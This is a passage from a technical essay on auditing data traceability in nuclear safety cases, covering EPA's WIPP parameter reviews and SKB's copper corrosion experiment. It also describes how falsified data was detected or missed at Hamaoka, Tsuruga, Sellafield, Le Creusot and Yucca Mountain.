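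Not every change made the result worse. EPA also updated six solubilities using a corrected model, and four of them went down. Plutonium and other elements in the +4 oxidation state (each atom has given up four electrons) became more than 300 times less soluble in one of the two brines. The test therefore shows the result with the values EPA considered most appropriate, not a worst case.

EPA concluded that the changes were not significant enough to require a new performance assessment, and it accepted the original calculation as a basis for its decision. Although a threefold increase in calculated releases is significant by most standards, it was acceptable because releases stayed below the limit. At a facility with releases at half the limit, the same corrections would have put them over it and led to a refusal.

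The test was also limited because DOE used its own models and left well over 1,500 parameters unchanged, so any error in those affected both calculations. But the work on the codes revealed that a code called NUTS had used the wrong solubilities for several radioactive elements in the original calculation, which the parameter records could not have shown. The solubilities were too high, so the error was on the cautious side.

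### Objections from the public

EPA certified the plant in May 1998. EPA's final rule, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998), records that members of the public had objected to the values for sorption coefficients, solubilities, the permeability of borehole plugs and the characteristics of brine pockets.

Commenters said that DOE's sorption experiments, which used crushed rock and small columns, did not represent conditions in the Culebra, the layer of rock through which groundwater could carry waste away from the site. EPA replied that the rock and brine samples were representative, and that the laboratory values should, if anything, overstate the mobility of the radioactive elements. EPA had also found that the measurements didn't fit DOE's uniform distributions, so it required logarithmic ones with the same limits. For uranium in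 one chemical form, this lowered the median sorption coefficient from 15 to 0.95 millilitres per gram.

EPA had a stronger argument that didn't depend on the exact coefficient. DOE had calculated that, with every other factor at its least favourable value, a coefficient of only 3 millilitres per gram would be enough to meet the limit for plutonium and americium. The lowest value in the ranges that DOE sampled for them was 20. Even if the experiments had overestimated the coefficients by a factor of six, releases of these two elements by this route would still be within the limit. Such a calculation can make up for poor traceability because it shows how wrong a value would have to be before the limit was exceeded.

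The argument doesn't cover uranium, whose range started at 0.03. In the Verification Test, uranium reached the site boundary in more of the runs than before, perhaps partly because of the lower median, but these releases were insignificant.

EPA's answer about solubility was less convincing. Commenters questioned the uncertainty range for elements in the +4 state. DOE considered its experimental data for these elements insufficient, so it had borrowed the range from elements in the +3 and +5 states. EPA replied that the experimental procedures were similar and that DOE had used the most extreme differences between model and experiment, which made the range wide. This judgement is plausible, but the data behind the range are still for other chemical states.

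Two other critics, John Bredehoeft and Walter Gerstle, objected to a model rather than a parameter value. They argued that gas pressure could open long single fractures in the anhydrite, but DOE's model did not allow for such fractures. EPA answered that their theory assumed unbroken, uniform rock, while the anhydrite at WIPP was already full of fractures, and field tests there had produced several fractures at once. Tracing parameters can't settle this dispute because the two models need different parameters.

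### Recertification: checking what changed

Congress requires EPA to recertify WIPP every five years. By the second recertification, the database, which Sandia kept in Carlsbad, had grown to about 1,700 parameters. Each new or changed value had its own data entry form, with signatures and references to supporting documents. Each supporting document had a number in an electronic records system.

This let EPA check only the changes. EPA's *Review of Changes to the WIPP Performance Assessment Parameters* (2010) covers all 255 changes since 2004, of which 109 were new parameters and 146 were new values for existing ones. During visits in May 2009 and February 2010, the reviewers compared every changed database entry, including its units and distribution, with its form. They also checked whether the forms were complete and signed, read the supporting documents, and tested whether the codes retrieved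 the right values from the database.

They also compared the old and new input files line by line to look for values typed in by hand, which are similar to the "hard-wired" data in SKB's instructions. As a result, several of these values were moved into the database. Others only controlled how a code ran, and Sandia added comments to the input files to explain them.

The reviewers found one mistake in the documentation, a wrongly identified table. Every database entry was correct, and Sandia retrieved all the documents quickly. This is a great improvement on 1997, although the two reviews are not directly comparable. EPA's main aim in 2010 was to check copying, documentation and traceability, whereas most of the challenges in 1997 concerned the choice of values.

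One of the changed values had already been through the first review. DOE originally assumed that drillers might need up to 11 days to control a flowing borehole, based on a 1978 blowout near the site. EPA challenged this figure, found that it changed the brine release by 197 percent, and accepted it after studying local drilling records. For the 2009 application, DOE cut it to 4.5 days, which reduces the calculated release, and EPA found the supporting document adequate. The database keeps a history of such changes, so an auditor can see the earlier value and ask why it was no longer appropriate.

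The 2010 review did not retrace the about 1,450 parameters that had not changed. This is reasonable for most of them. But some had passed in 1997 only because they had little effect on the model's results then, and DOE had since introduced new chemistry models. A model change can make a parameter important even if its database entry stays the same. Repeating the sensitivity analysis after each major model change would identify such parameters with much less work than rereading all the records.

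For the next application, Sandia collected its parameter documentation in a single volume. *Parameter Summary Report for the 2014 Compliance Recertification Application* (Kicker and Herrick, 2013) is 339 pages long, with separate technical, QA and management reviews. Equivalent information had previously been attached to the application itself.

### The price of checking everything

If tracing one value takes half a day, eight values take four working days, the 255 changes take about 128, and all 1,600 original parameters take 800. EPA certainly spread its effort less evenly, since it gave most parameters only an initial look and ran dozens of simulations for some of the others. But a full review needs a team and many months, while one consultant can do a spot check alongside other work.

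Reviewing every parameter gave EPA a list of the values to correct. A random sample of eight of the 1,600 parameters would have had about a 26 percent chance of including any of the 58 that EPA challenged, and a 2.5 percent chance of including any of the five that conflicted with DOE's records. Even a random sample of 58 would have had a more than 80 percent chance of missing all five. An expert choosing eight by judgement might well have picked the shear resistance of the waste, because it had a large effect on releases, but would have had less reason to pick the waste permeability, whose error was small and whose listed parameter the code didn't use.

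Some of EPA's advantage came from its access to Sandia rather than the number of values it checked. Its reviewers could open Sandia's files, demand missing records and order a new calculation. The Swedish consultants had none of these powers in 2012. If they had, eight traces at SKB would probably have settled which solubilities the transport code had used. EPA's review of all 1,600 parameters at WIPP would have produced a much longer list of values that nobody outside Sandia could explain if its reviewers had lacked those powers.

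## Audits on site, from the database back to the laboratory

In its 2010 review, EPA checked the 255 changed parameters at Sandia and found every database entry correct. But a data entry form can be complete and signed even if the measurements behind it are poor. To assess the measurements, an auditor has to examine laboratory notebooks and calibration records, or question the people who did the work.

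EPA's *Onsite Technical Review Report of Sandia National Laboratories Carlsbad* (2023) describes a visit to Sandia's records centre in the week of 5 December 2022. Two EPA staff and two contractors attended in person, and three more people took part remotely. They examined six topics, many connected with problems that had slowed the latest recertification. They mainly wanted to know whether Sandia's internal reviewers caught mistakes before DOE sent the work to EPA. EPA states that the visit was not a QA audit, and the topics were not a random sample of Sandia's work.

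### Reviews that missed the chemistry

Under Sandia's procedure, a technical reviewer who has not worked on the project checks, among other things, whether the document's calculations are accurate and the data support the conclusions. A QA reviewer and a manager then review it. All three write their comments on forms that Sandia keeps, so EPA could see what the reviewers had asked as well as the final report.

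Some of the weakest reviews were of the chemical database that Sandia uses to calculate how much plutonium and similar elements can dissolve in brine. Sandia had updated the database for DOE's 2019 application, and to meet the deadline, reviewers did much of the technical, QA and management review at the same time. Many of the comments were editorial, and some reviewers asked no probing questions about why Sandia needed the new data or how the data would affect the performance assessment. Sandia's own plan required staff to compare the database's predictions with measurements, but EPA found no such comparison in the report on the update. The new data included unsuitable values for EDTA, an organic chemical that binds metals. As a result, Sandia underestimated the solubility of elements in the +3 state, which tends to make the repository look safer. EPA had to ask for more calculations to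 find out how much the database errors mattered.

In interviews, Sandia's staff said they had searched the literature for suitable values but had not documented the searches, a gap that auditors could not have found from the files alone. They also didn't explain why they had added untested values for lead. An auditor tracing those values back would have reached a respectable publication and might have stopped there, without learning whether anyone had considered alternatives.

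Sandia had rightly rejected its own lead measurements, because some were below the concentration that the instrument could reliably detect. A Sandia researcher had nevertheless used flawed lead data in a paper published in 2015, and EPA recommended that Sandia consider withdrawing it. Experiments on colloids made of mineral fragments had a similar problem. Some results had error bars that extended below zero, which is impossible for a concentration.

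In the colloid work, one reviewer questioned the method early enough to change the experiment, though only the review form records this. The researcher had saturated the brine with the same mineral as the particles, so new mineral could have formed on them and made them grow. The researcher attributed the growth to particles sticking together and dismissed the reviewer's concern. The reviewer accepted the answer, and Sandia issued the report. A later Sandia report criticised the data, and no recent performance assessment has used them.

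The same procedure worked well for a report on steel corrosion. After a reviewer questioned the experimental setup, the author removed the corrosion rates and several figures. EPA therefore concluded that Sandia's problem was more that staff didn't follow the procedure than the procedure itself.

### Calibrations that lapsed during testing

EPA also examined tests of the waste's shear resistance. DOE wanted a better lower limit for this parameter than the one based on San Francisco Bay mud. Between August 2011 and October 2012, Sandia put samples of artificial degraded waste into a flume and measured how strongly the water had to flow to erode them.

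Sandia's rules required staff to recalibrate the system that recorded the data every six months, unless the lead researcher justified a different interval in writing. The dates in the records show two lapses:

| Calibrated | Next calibration due | Next calibration done | Days overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2011 | 15 September 2011 | 5 December 2011 | 81 |
| 5 December 2011 | 5 June 2012 | 10 July 2012 | 35 |

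Together the lapses cover 116 of the 424 days (27 percent) between the first test and the last. Sandia reviewed the notebooks in January and February 2012 but did not notice the first lapse. It noticed the second in November 2012, a month after testing ended.

Later checks showed that the system had stayed within tolerance, so the data were still usable. Sandia's reviewer told EPA that he or she had not opened a formal corrective action because the lapses hadn't affected the final data. EPA disagreed, writing that a quality testing programme "should not have to rely on luck". EPA seems right, because if the instrument had drifted, Sandia would have found out only after eroding the samples and would have had to repeat the tests.

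The notebooks also recorded problems that a final report might easily have omitted. The system's memory filled up and it stored nothing for four tests, but staff could still evaluate the results from readings they had written in the notebook by hand. Two samples kept moving into the flume while the researchers were at lunch. EPA praised Sandia for recording all this openly and found that Sandia had met over 99 percent of the hundreds of requirements in six procedures. This percentage isn't very informative, because the requirements range from calibrating instruments to using an acceptable kind of ink.

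The simplest trace went well. EPA's team took the drilling rate and the probabilities of three ways of plugging a borehole from the database and compared these four parameters with the data entry form. The form contained values, justifications and signatures, and the database listed the references for current and earlier versions. The three probabilities, 0.403, 0.331 and 0.266, add up to 1.

EPA recommended that Sandia use a larger pool of reviewers who are further removed from the work. It wanted these reviewers to check calibrations, detection limits and the likely effect on the performance assessment. It also asked DOE to supervise Sandia more closely. Sandia had already written a new plan for testing changes to the chemical database, and EPA intends to check on later visits whether staff follow it.

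### Twenty years in the rock

In Sweden, auditors reviewed a single experiment in similar depth. In 1999 SKB installed two copper tubes in boreholes at its underground laboratory at Äspö, surrounded them with bentonite clay and heated them from the inside. It had planned to recover them after five years but left them until September 2019. The tubes and their clay, called parcels S2 and A3, are part of the test series LOT (Long term test of buffer material). Small copper plates in the clay, called coupons, provided a second measurement of corrosion.

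SSM asked Galson Sciences and a corrosion professor from the University of Virginia to review the QA of the copper analysis. Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021) report in *Review Assignment for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority* that the review took place mostly by video because of the pandemic. The reviewers sent SKB questions before each of three meetings, and SKB answered in writing and in discussion. SSM's staff visited the corrosion laboratories in Stockholm without the consultants and examined two of the coupons under a microscope.

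SKB supplied its plans for the project, the drilling and the division of the parcels, along with comments from the three reviewers of its corrosion report. In Stockholm, SSM also read the project's risk list, an audit of the laboratories' predecessor and the steering group's minutes. From these records and SKB's answers, Hicks and colleagues could reconstruct most of the recovery. SKB had intended to drill around the parcels without cooling water, because water makes the clay swell. But the holes around A3 went off course, so the contractor had to use a wet method for the remaining rock and pump the water away. The team used the original drawings and a metal detector to find the coupons without scratching them.

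The consultants also checked a selection of the coupons' weight losses against the corrosion report, using the delivery form with which SKB had entered them in its database, SICADA, and the output of a database query. They mention no discrepancies but don't say how many values they compared. The trace was short and began at the delivery form rather than at the balance used to weigh the coupons.

SKB's plan listed a detailed description of the copper analysis method as a project deliverable, but SKB didn't supply one, because a contractor was responsible for the work. The consultants also didn't see the work orders or the laboratories' internal QA documents. During the Stockholm visit, SSM learned that the laboratories had not been accredited for their analytical methods since 2016, though they followed published standards where they could, including one for removing corrosion products before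 weighing.

The meetings showed that SKB's experts had not understood one laboratory's electron microscope and diffraction work in detail, and had put its conclusions into the report as they received them. A report would be unlikely to mention this. SKB was responsible for the report's conclusions, but on this point nobody at SKB could have caught a mistake by the laboratory.

### Records that nobody made in 1999

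SSM had already commissioned QA reviews of SKB's experiments, also with help from Galson Sciences, and those reviews included the LOT parcels that SKB recovered earlier. Baldwin and Hicks found suitable laboratory procedures in 2009, but these can't replace observations that an older experiment needed at the start. SKB set up LOT under test plans from the 1990s, before it introduced its current project management system.

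The most serious omission was that nobody had examined the copper surfaces before installation. SKB had two reference coupons that had spent the 20 years in dry storage, but nobody had examined those beforehand either. After cleaning, the reference coupons had 36 and 40 pits per square centimetre deeper than 6 micrometres, more than the 10 to 28 on the coupons buried in clay. Some of the pits were probably machining damage, but SKB could not tell how many. The preparation method was poorly documented, and SKB did not know why each coupon had one milled side and one polished side.

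Before installation, somebody had also dipped two coupons in a growth medium for bacteria, a step missing from the original plan. SKB had failed to store the details in SICADA and has since lost them. It thinks the medium probably contained bacteria that produce sulphide, which corrodes copper.

SKB could partly make up for the missing records by measuring average corrosion in two ways. The coupons' weight loss corresponded to a depth of 0.7 to 1.3 micrometres, and the copper found in the clay around them corresponded to 0.5 to 1.2 micrometres. This resembles the use of corroborating data to qualify old measurements at WIPP. The comparison works for the average depth but not for pits, because weight loss does not show where on the coupon the metal came from.

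### The dispute over the copper

The audit attracted unusual attention because critics of the repository thought SKB had delayed recovering the parcels to suppress debate about corrosion. On 30 September 2020, SSM and the consultants met representatives of MKG, a Swedish environmental organisation that scrutinises nuclear waste plans, and of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation. Two corrosion researchers connected with the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), Peter Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, also took part.

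Much of the disagreement is about when the copper corroded. SKB believes that most of the corrosion happened early, while air trapped during installation still supplied oxygen. The critics argued that microbes could have consumed much of that oxygen first. If so, some of the corrosion must have happened without oxygen and might continue in a sealed repository.

The hottest part of tube A3 lost an average of 13.8 micrometres of copper in 20 years, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the 47 millimetres of copper in SKB's corrosion calculations would last about 67,000 years, which is too short for a repository that has to isolate waste for hundreds of thousands of years. Hicks and colleagues reject 0.7 micrometres a year as a long-term rate. They think the hot part of the tube drew oxygen from the cooler parts, which wouldn't happen on an evenly heated canister. They also cite a similar tube,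 A2, which had lost 9.6 micrometres when SKB recovered it after six years. At that rate, A3 would have lost 32 micrometres in 20 years instead of 13.8.

The comparison supports SKB's view that corrosion slowed, but it can't show that corrosion nearly stopped. The difference between the two tubes is 4.2 micrometres over 14 extra years, or 0.3 a year, and at that rate 47 millimetres would last about 160,000 years. The difference may instead come from different amounts of oxygen in the parcels. The coupons recovered after about a year or two had lost 3.7 to 4.8 micrometres, those recovered after six years 1.5 to 2.5, and those recovered after 20 years 0.7 to 1.3. Corrosion can't reverse, so differences between parcels must be larger than the slow long-term effect that both sides want to measure.

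The consultants did not write a separate reply to the critics. They used the objections to prepare questions for SKB, and their report contains these answers:

| Objection | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Microbes may have consumed the oxygen | SKB considers this unlikely, but nobody measured the microbes |
| SKB did not study the hottest copper closely enough | No microscope sections of the hottest part of A3, but SKB measured the copper in the clay beside it |
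| The location of the microscope sections is unclear | Correct |
| Water may have filled the gaps before the heaters came on | Possible, because the timing is uncertain |
| Oxygen may have leaked in later | SKB can't rule it out |
| Estimates of tube corrosion omit material left on the copper | Correct, but SKB considers the amount too small to matter |
| SKB controls publication | SKB wrote the report with the laboratories, which issued none of their own |

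In its answer about the material left on the tubes, SKB described films about 1 micrometre thick. By SKB's conversion for one coupon, such a film contains the copper from about 0.7 micrometres of corrosion. Adding this raises the largest estimated depth, 13.8 micrometres at the hottest part, by only 5 percent, but more than quadruples the estimate of 0.2 micrometres at the coolest part. Including the films therefore weakens the apparent effect of temperature.

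SKB also calculated that the parcels had initially contained enough oxygen to corrode a whole tube to an average depth of 13.2 micrometres. The actual averages were about 1.5 micrometres for S2 and 5.1 for A3. Trapped oxygen could therefore account for all the corrosion, but the calculation doesn't show that it did, because it leaves out any oxygen consumed by microbes or minerals.

Hicks and colleagues concluded that SKB's management and QA were appropriate and that the results gave no evidence against its interpretation. But they couldn't be certain that most of the corrosion happened early, and they couldn't rule out local attack, because some pits contained corrosion products. With so much unmeasured, the lack of contrary evidence is weak support for SKB's interpretation, and the earlier parcels support it better.

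A marked-up copy of Hicks and colleagues' report shows how they changed its summary between the draft of February 2021 and the final version in March. They first wrote that the longer experiment gave SKB more data over time, then changed this to say only that the exposure was longer, which is more accurate because the number of coupons had not increased. The consultants also changed "the temperature dependence" of corrosion to "some temperature dependence". Their main conclusion stayed the same.

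### A British inspection of data and models

British regulators inspected the whole system for handling data at Radioactive Waste Management (RWM), the company responsible for planning a repository. In 2016, RWM produced a generic safety case, which was not tied to a site because nobody had identified one. The Environment Agency and Office for Nuclear Regulation's annual report *Geological disposal of radioactive waste* (2017) summarises their inspection of how RWM and its contractors had used data and models in that case.

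The regulators found that RWM had improved its procedures since an inspection in 2014 and that its system now ensured "good traceability of data". Staff and contractors knew the procedures well and understood why they mattered. The regulators also saw room for improvement in several areas, but the summary doesn't list these areas or give the number of values traced. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the favourable verdict is based on tracing values and how much on interviews. This matters because Sandia also had a sound procedure, and some of its reviewers didn't follow it.

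RWM had not yet managed new measurements from a real site, which is the hardest part of the task. In 2013 it had stopped work on a data management system for site investigations, and it was only planning how to resume. The Environment Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation warned that a delay to this system could hold up their decisions on boreholes. They also kept open a formal issue about RWM's audits of its suppliers. If RWM doesn't check its contractors' records, inspectors who visit RWM will see only what the contractors chose to deliver.

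### Time and trust

On-site audits are slow. Four people spent a week at Sandia, which is at most 20 person-days, not counting the remote participants, the preparation or the report, which appeared seven months later. That would be enough time for 40 simple traces at half a day each, but the team went through two notebooks, a supplement and six procedures for the shear resistance tests alone. The LOT review took six months from the first meeting to the final report and covered only the copper in two parcels. The organisation under review also has to find documents, answer questions and release staff for interviews.

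Even with this effort, auditors have to accept some statements without proof. SKB told the consultants that internal documents from 1999 already mentioned running the experiment for 20 years, which matters for the accusation of deliberate delay. Hicks and colleagues attribute this statement to SKB but don't cite the documents. They also rely on SKB's estimate that the samples spent less than an hour in dry air after recovery, although somebody could check it against the days of film that SKB kept. One of SKB's plans said that an independent auditor would follow the recovery work. No auditor attended, and the consultants assumed that SKB had forgotten to update the plan.

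Neither EPA's team nor the consultants repeated a measurement. Agreement among a notebook, a data file and a database entry can't rule out a misread instrument or an invented reading. At LOT, somebody could still check the results independently, because SKB has stored the copper tubes, including the hottest part of A3 that it has not yet examined under a microscope.

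## Falsified and misreported data that passed review

A traceability audit compares records with one another, and a person who falsifies a measurement usually writes the records too. An invented reading can therefore have a date, a signature and an entry in the right database. Critics can object that such audits check paperwork rather than truth. Five cases from the nuclear industry test this objection. Tracing would probably have exposed two of them, but in the most recent case the records behind the number could all have been genuine.

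### Earthquake waves chosen for the result

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka nuclear plant stands in the expected source area of a major earthquake on Japan's Pacific coast and has been idle since 2011. To restart units 3 and 4, Chubu needed Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to approve the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Engineers estimate this motion by calculating artificial seismic waves. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of waves under different conditions and used the set closest to the average.

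Chubu Electric's staff had actually used two other methods, according to a company report that Kyodo describes in Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. At least 105 times between 2012 and fiscal 2021, they generated many combinations of waves and chose one combination. In at least three cases in fiscal 2018, they first picked the "average" wave they wanted and then adjusted the others to fit.

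A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the first method can achieve. Suppose that each wave has a single strength, with an average of 100 over all possible waves and a standard deviation of 25. The averages of honest groups of 20 will then have a standard deviation of $25/\sqrt{20}$, or about 5.6. The lowest of 100 random draws typically lies 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so an engineer who generates 100 groups and keeps the lowest can expect an average of about

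$$100 - 2.5\times\frac{25}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 86$$

An auditor will find 20 properly calculated waves and a representative wave close to their average. Choosing the representative wave first lets the engineer manipulate the result even more. With enough waves to pick from, the engineer can choose one with a strength of 75 and find 19 others that average about the same. A group of 20 chosen honestly would have an average that low about four times in a million.

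A backward trace from the chosen wave would lead only to the 20 waves in the file. The auditor has to trace forward from the computer runs to find the calculations that Chubu discarded, as with the three unused sorption tests in the earlier example. She could also calculate a few hundred waves herself. If their average is close to 100, a company average of 86 should occur by chance about six times in 1,000. One such result is only grounds for suspicion, but the probability of four independent ones occurring by chance would be less than one in 100 million.

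An audit of the records could still have found a warning sign. Chubu admitted that it had not documented its requirements for generating the waves or its criteria for selecting the representative one. An auditor who asked for the reasons behind the choice, and not only the source of the number, would have found none on record. That gap is enough reason to refuse to call the value justified, though it doesn't prove fraud.

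The NRA broadly approved the ground motion in September 2023, more than nine years after Chubu's first application, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). It learned of the problem in February 2025 from a whistleblower outside the company. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports that NRA officials began interviewing Chubu's staff that May, and that the company tried to hide the misconduct, including by overwriting data. Chubu disclosed the matter publicly on 5 January 2026.

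By then, people inside Chubu had known for years. An independent committee concluded that the falsification began by around 2012 and that senior managers dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Kyodo dates the first warnings to 2018. The committee didn't link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit, according to *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

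The committee examined 225 suspect assessments. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the committee found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of them and could not decide the other 17 because the records were inadequate.

NRA chief Shinsuke Yamanaka called the affair "a fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*) and said the NRA would suspend its review. Chubu withdrew both applications on 25 September, the first time an operator had done so because of misconduct. On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case in the most serious of four categories. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, Xinhua, 2026) adds that the authorities were expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the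 year.

The NRA has so far resisted running its own analyses as a cross-check, although doing so would address the problem directly. *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports that the NRA refused a request for such analyses from one of the party's members of parliament in November 2026. Independent calculations take staff and computing time, but they are the only check on this kind of selection that requires neither honest company records nor an informant.

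### Borehole descriptions rewritten in 80 places

NRA reviewers noticed altered data in an earlier case. Japan Atomic Power Company (JAPC) applied in November 2015 to restart unit 2 at Tsuruga. The outcome depended heavily on whether a fault under the reactor building was active, and JAPC's evidence included descriptions of the rock and sediment in its drill cores. In February 2020 the NRA pointed out that JAPC had rewritten these descriptions. RNA News' *Data rewriting and erroneous statements* (2022) reports rewriting in 80 places.

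A geologist can have good reasons to change a description, such as when a laboratory finds under a microscope that a layter that looked crushed to the naked eye is intact. But the first description is still evidence, and it should stay in the file with the date and reason for the change. If the new text replaces it, a reader can't tell what the geologist saw from what someone later concluded.

An auditor can catch this by comparing only two versions of the same document, or the original field description with the one in the application. This is about the easiest kind of falsification for a backward trace to find. Deciding which version is correct takes more work, because somebody has to re-examine the cores.

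The NRA suspended its review over the doubts about the data and resumed it in September 2023, after JAPC had amended the application. In November 2024 it refused approval, the first refusal under the standards Japan introduced after the Fukushima accident. The refusal was over another fault near the reactor, the K fault, and not the rewriting. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's trade association, explains that the dispute was about whether the K fault was active and continued further. NRA staff had inspected the site in June 2024, after telling JAPC that it would be hard to rule out activity on the fault.

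Correcting the records let the review continue but didn't settle whether the site was suitable. JAPC still disagrees with the refusal. It plans further surveys until fiscal 2027 and then intends to reapply, according to Japan Energy Hub's *JAPC aims to complete first round of additional Tsuruga 2 surveys* (2025).

### Pellet diameters at Sellafield

Someone tracing a value has much less evidence to use if the first record is false. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel pellets, which contain uranium and plutonium, at Sellafield. A machine measured the diameter of every pellet and rejected those outside the specification. Workers then measured a small sample again by hand. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that the false data came from this second check. According to *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, the workers used spreadsheets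 to falsify the figures.

BNFL told the British safety regulator about the problem in September 1999. It first said that the problem affected pellets for a later shipment, not the fuel already on its way to Japan. But a minister later told Parliament that a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate report had confirmed that four affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000). BNFL had underestimated the extent of the problem, which is a common risk when an organisation investigates itself quickly.

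The inspectorate blamed "a systematic management failure". It couldn't establish a motive, but the work was tedious, the plant was badly laid out for the people doing it, and staff could easily manipulate the computer system that logged the data. The inspectorate and the government considered the fuel safe because the machine had already checked every pellet.

That argument is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the machine. A second measurement is meant to reveal errors in the first, and false figures can't do this. The fuel was probably safe, but it had only one working check instead of two.

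An auditor who followed the hand measurements backward would have ended at the spreadsheet, which contained the false number. To get any further she could have tested the numbers themselves. Suppose that a worker fills in part of a sample by copying readings from another. (The sizes here are invented.) If readings are rounded to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre and have a standard deviation $s$ of 4 thousandths, two unrelated readings agree with a probability of about

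$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,s} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\times 4} \approx 0.07$$

The probability that ten readings in a row agree by chance is about 3 in a trillion. Comparing 100 samples of 200 readings with one another, at every starting position, takes about 180 million comparisons, so the chance of even one accidental match of ten readings is about one in 2,000. A match would therefore be strong evidence of copying, provided that the measurements are independent.

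This test can't catch somebody who types plausible new numbers. To catch that, the auditor can use the machine's readings, which BNFL also recorded. The average of 200 genuine hand measurements would be uncertain by about $4/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre. If the average of the invented figures differs from the machine's average for the same pellets by a thousandth of a millimetre, the gap is more than three times what chance would normally produce. The two instruments may also disagree by a constant amount, so she should look for batches where the difference is unusual. She could also remeasure some of the stored pellets.

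BNFL disciplined the people involved and had to keep the plant shut until the inspectorate accepted its new procedures and safety arrangements. The inspectorate made 15 recommendations. To decide whether BNFL had carried them out, inspectors inspected the plant and interviewed staff as well as examining records, as Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL meets safety targets* describes.

### Manufacturing files that did not match the steel's history

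A defect in the metal led to a check of the paperwork at Areva's Le Creusot forge in France, which made heavy steel parts for reactors. In late 2014, steel in some zones of the reactor vessel for Flamanville, a plant under construction in Normandy, was found to have the wrong composition and to be less tough than expected. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, then told Areva to review the quality of the forge's work.

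Areva's first review went back only to 2010. NS Energy quotes ASN as calling it "relatively superficial", and at the end of 2015 ASN asked Areva to extend the review back to at least 2004, when the forge made the first parts for Flamanville's type of reactor. Areva then found production files with inconsistencies, changes and omissions in the manufacturing parameters or test results. World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks* reports that about 50 of the affected parts were thought to be in service in French plants.

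Choosing 2010 as the starting date could have concealed the problem, for the same reason that a random sample gives no information about items missing from the list. De Clercq reports that Areva eventually began reviewing 6,000 manufacturing files from 1965 to 2013. At half a day per file, the review would take 3,000 working days, almost four times the estimate for all the original WIPP parameters. A forged part may stay in a reactor for decades, so an operator can't dismiss a file because it is old.

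ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) reports that investigations in 2016 identified 89 irregularities concerning reactors run by the French utility EDF. Most seem to have had little effect on safety. *Majority Of Most Significant Le Creusot Cases Do Not Pose Safety Challenges* (Dalton, 2016) reports that ASN examined the 23 cases with the greatest potential importance and concluded that 21 did not call the component's safety into question. Nobody could have identified the other two without reviewing the rest.

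ASN extended the review to every file for components forged at the plant and required particular results before EDF's reactors could restart. It also introduced stricter monitoring of manufacturing. According to ASN, the case exposed the limits of a system in which manufacturers and operators are responsible for the first checks. Areva found the irregularities by tracing through the files once ASN made it search properly. That search began decades after some of the irregularities occurred, and only after findings about the steel had prompted ASN to ask.

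### Emails about Yucca Mountain

DOE also planned to bury spent fuel and other high-level waste inside Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It needed to estimate infiltration, the amount of rain and melted snow that seeps into the mountain, because this water could eventually reach the waste. Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) built the infiltration model.

Lawyers working for DOE found the problem by accident while screening millions of emails to decide which were confidential. Messages from some USGS staff suggested that they were not following the QA requirements and might have made up documentation. The first emails dated from May 1998, but DOE did not learn of them until December 2004. It took no specific action until the following March, the Las Vegas Sun reports. On 16 March 2005 the Energy Secretary announced that USGS employees might have falsified documentation of their work (Bodman,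 2005, *Statement From Secretary of Energy, Samuel Bodman*).

The US Department of Energy (DOE) examined the questions raised by the emails separately. One evaluation covered the technical effects, another covered quality assurance, and DOE's inspector general investigated possible misconduct. DOE's technical report found no problem with the infiltration rates. Other data supported the rates, and scientists studying similar environments had obtained comparable results. Three outside experts reviewed the report.

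DOE nevertheless had Sandia redo the computer models because the original work had not complied with the QA rules, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). Opponents of the repository suspected that scientists had changed data to reach the conclusion DOE wanted. Because the record of the work was unreliable, DOE could argue that the answer was right but couldn't show that the scientists had reached it properly. NWTRB, the federal board that reviews DOE's nuclear waste work, also later evaluated the revised estimates.

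The terminology for the problem was also controversial. Two US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff members read all the emails they were given and sorted the problems into four categories. One of them explained in *terminology for USGS issue* (Fedors, 2006) that they had avoided the phrase "falsification of data" because they saw no indication that anyone had intentionally falsified data that might change the model's results. This distinction is sensible because a false date on a QA form and a false rainfall measurement are both dishonest, but only the false measurement can directly change the calculated dose. An auditor should report which record is wrong and what depends on it before commenting on intent.

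### Which checks would have worked

The five cases differ mainly in whether a true record still existed for an auditor to find.

| Case | Would a backward trace have found it? | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamaoka seismic waves | Probably not, but it would have found no documented selection criteria | All the computer runs; independent calculation; an informant |
| Tsuruga borehole descriptions | Yes, if it reached the original descriptions | Another look at the drill cores |
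| Sellafield pellet diameters | Probably not, because the first record was false | Tests for copied or invented numbers; the machine's readings; new measurements |
| Le Creusot manufacturing files | Often, if the original test results survived | Tests of the steel |
| Yucca Mountain QA records | Doubtful, because the suspect documents were the QA records themselves | Emails and interviews; repeating the work |

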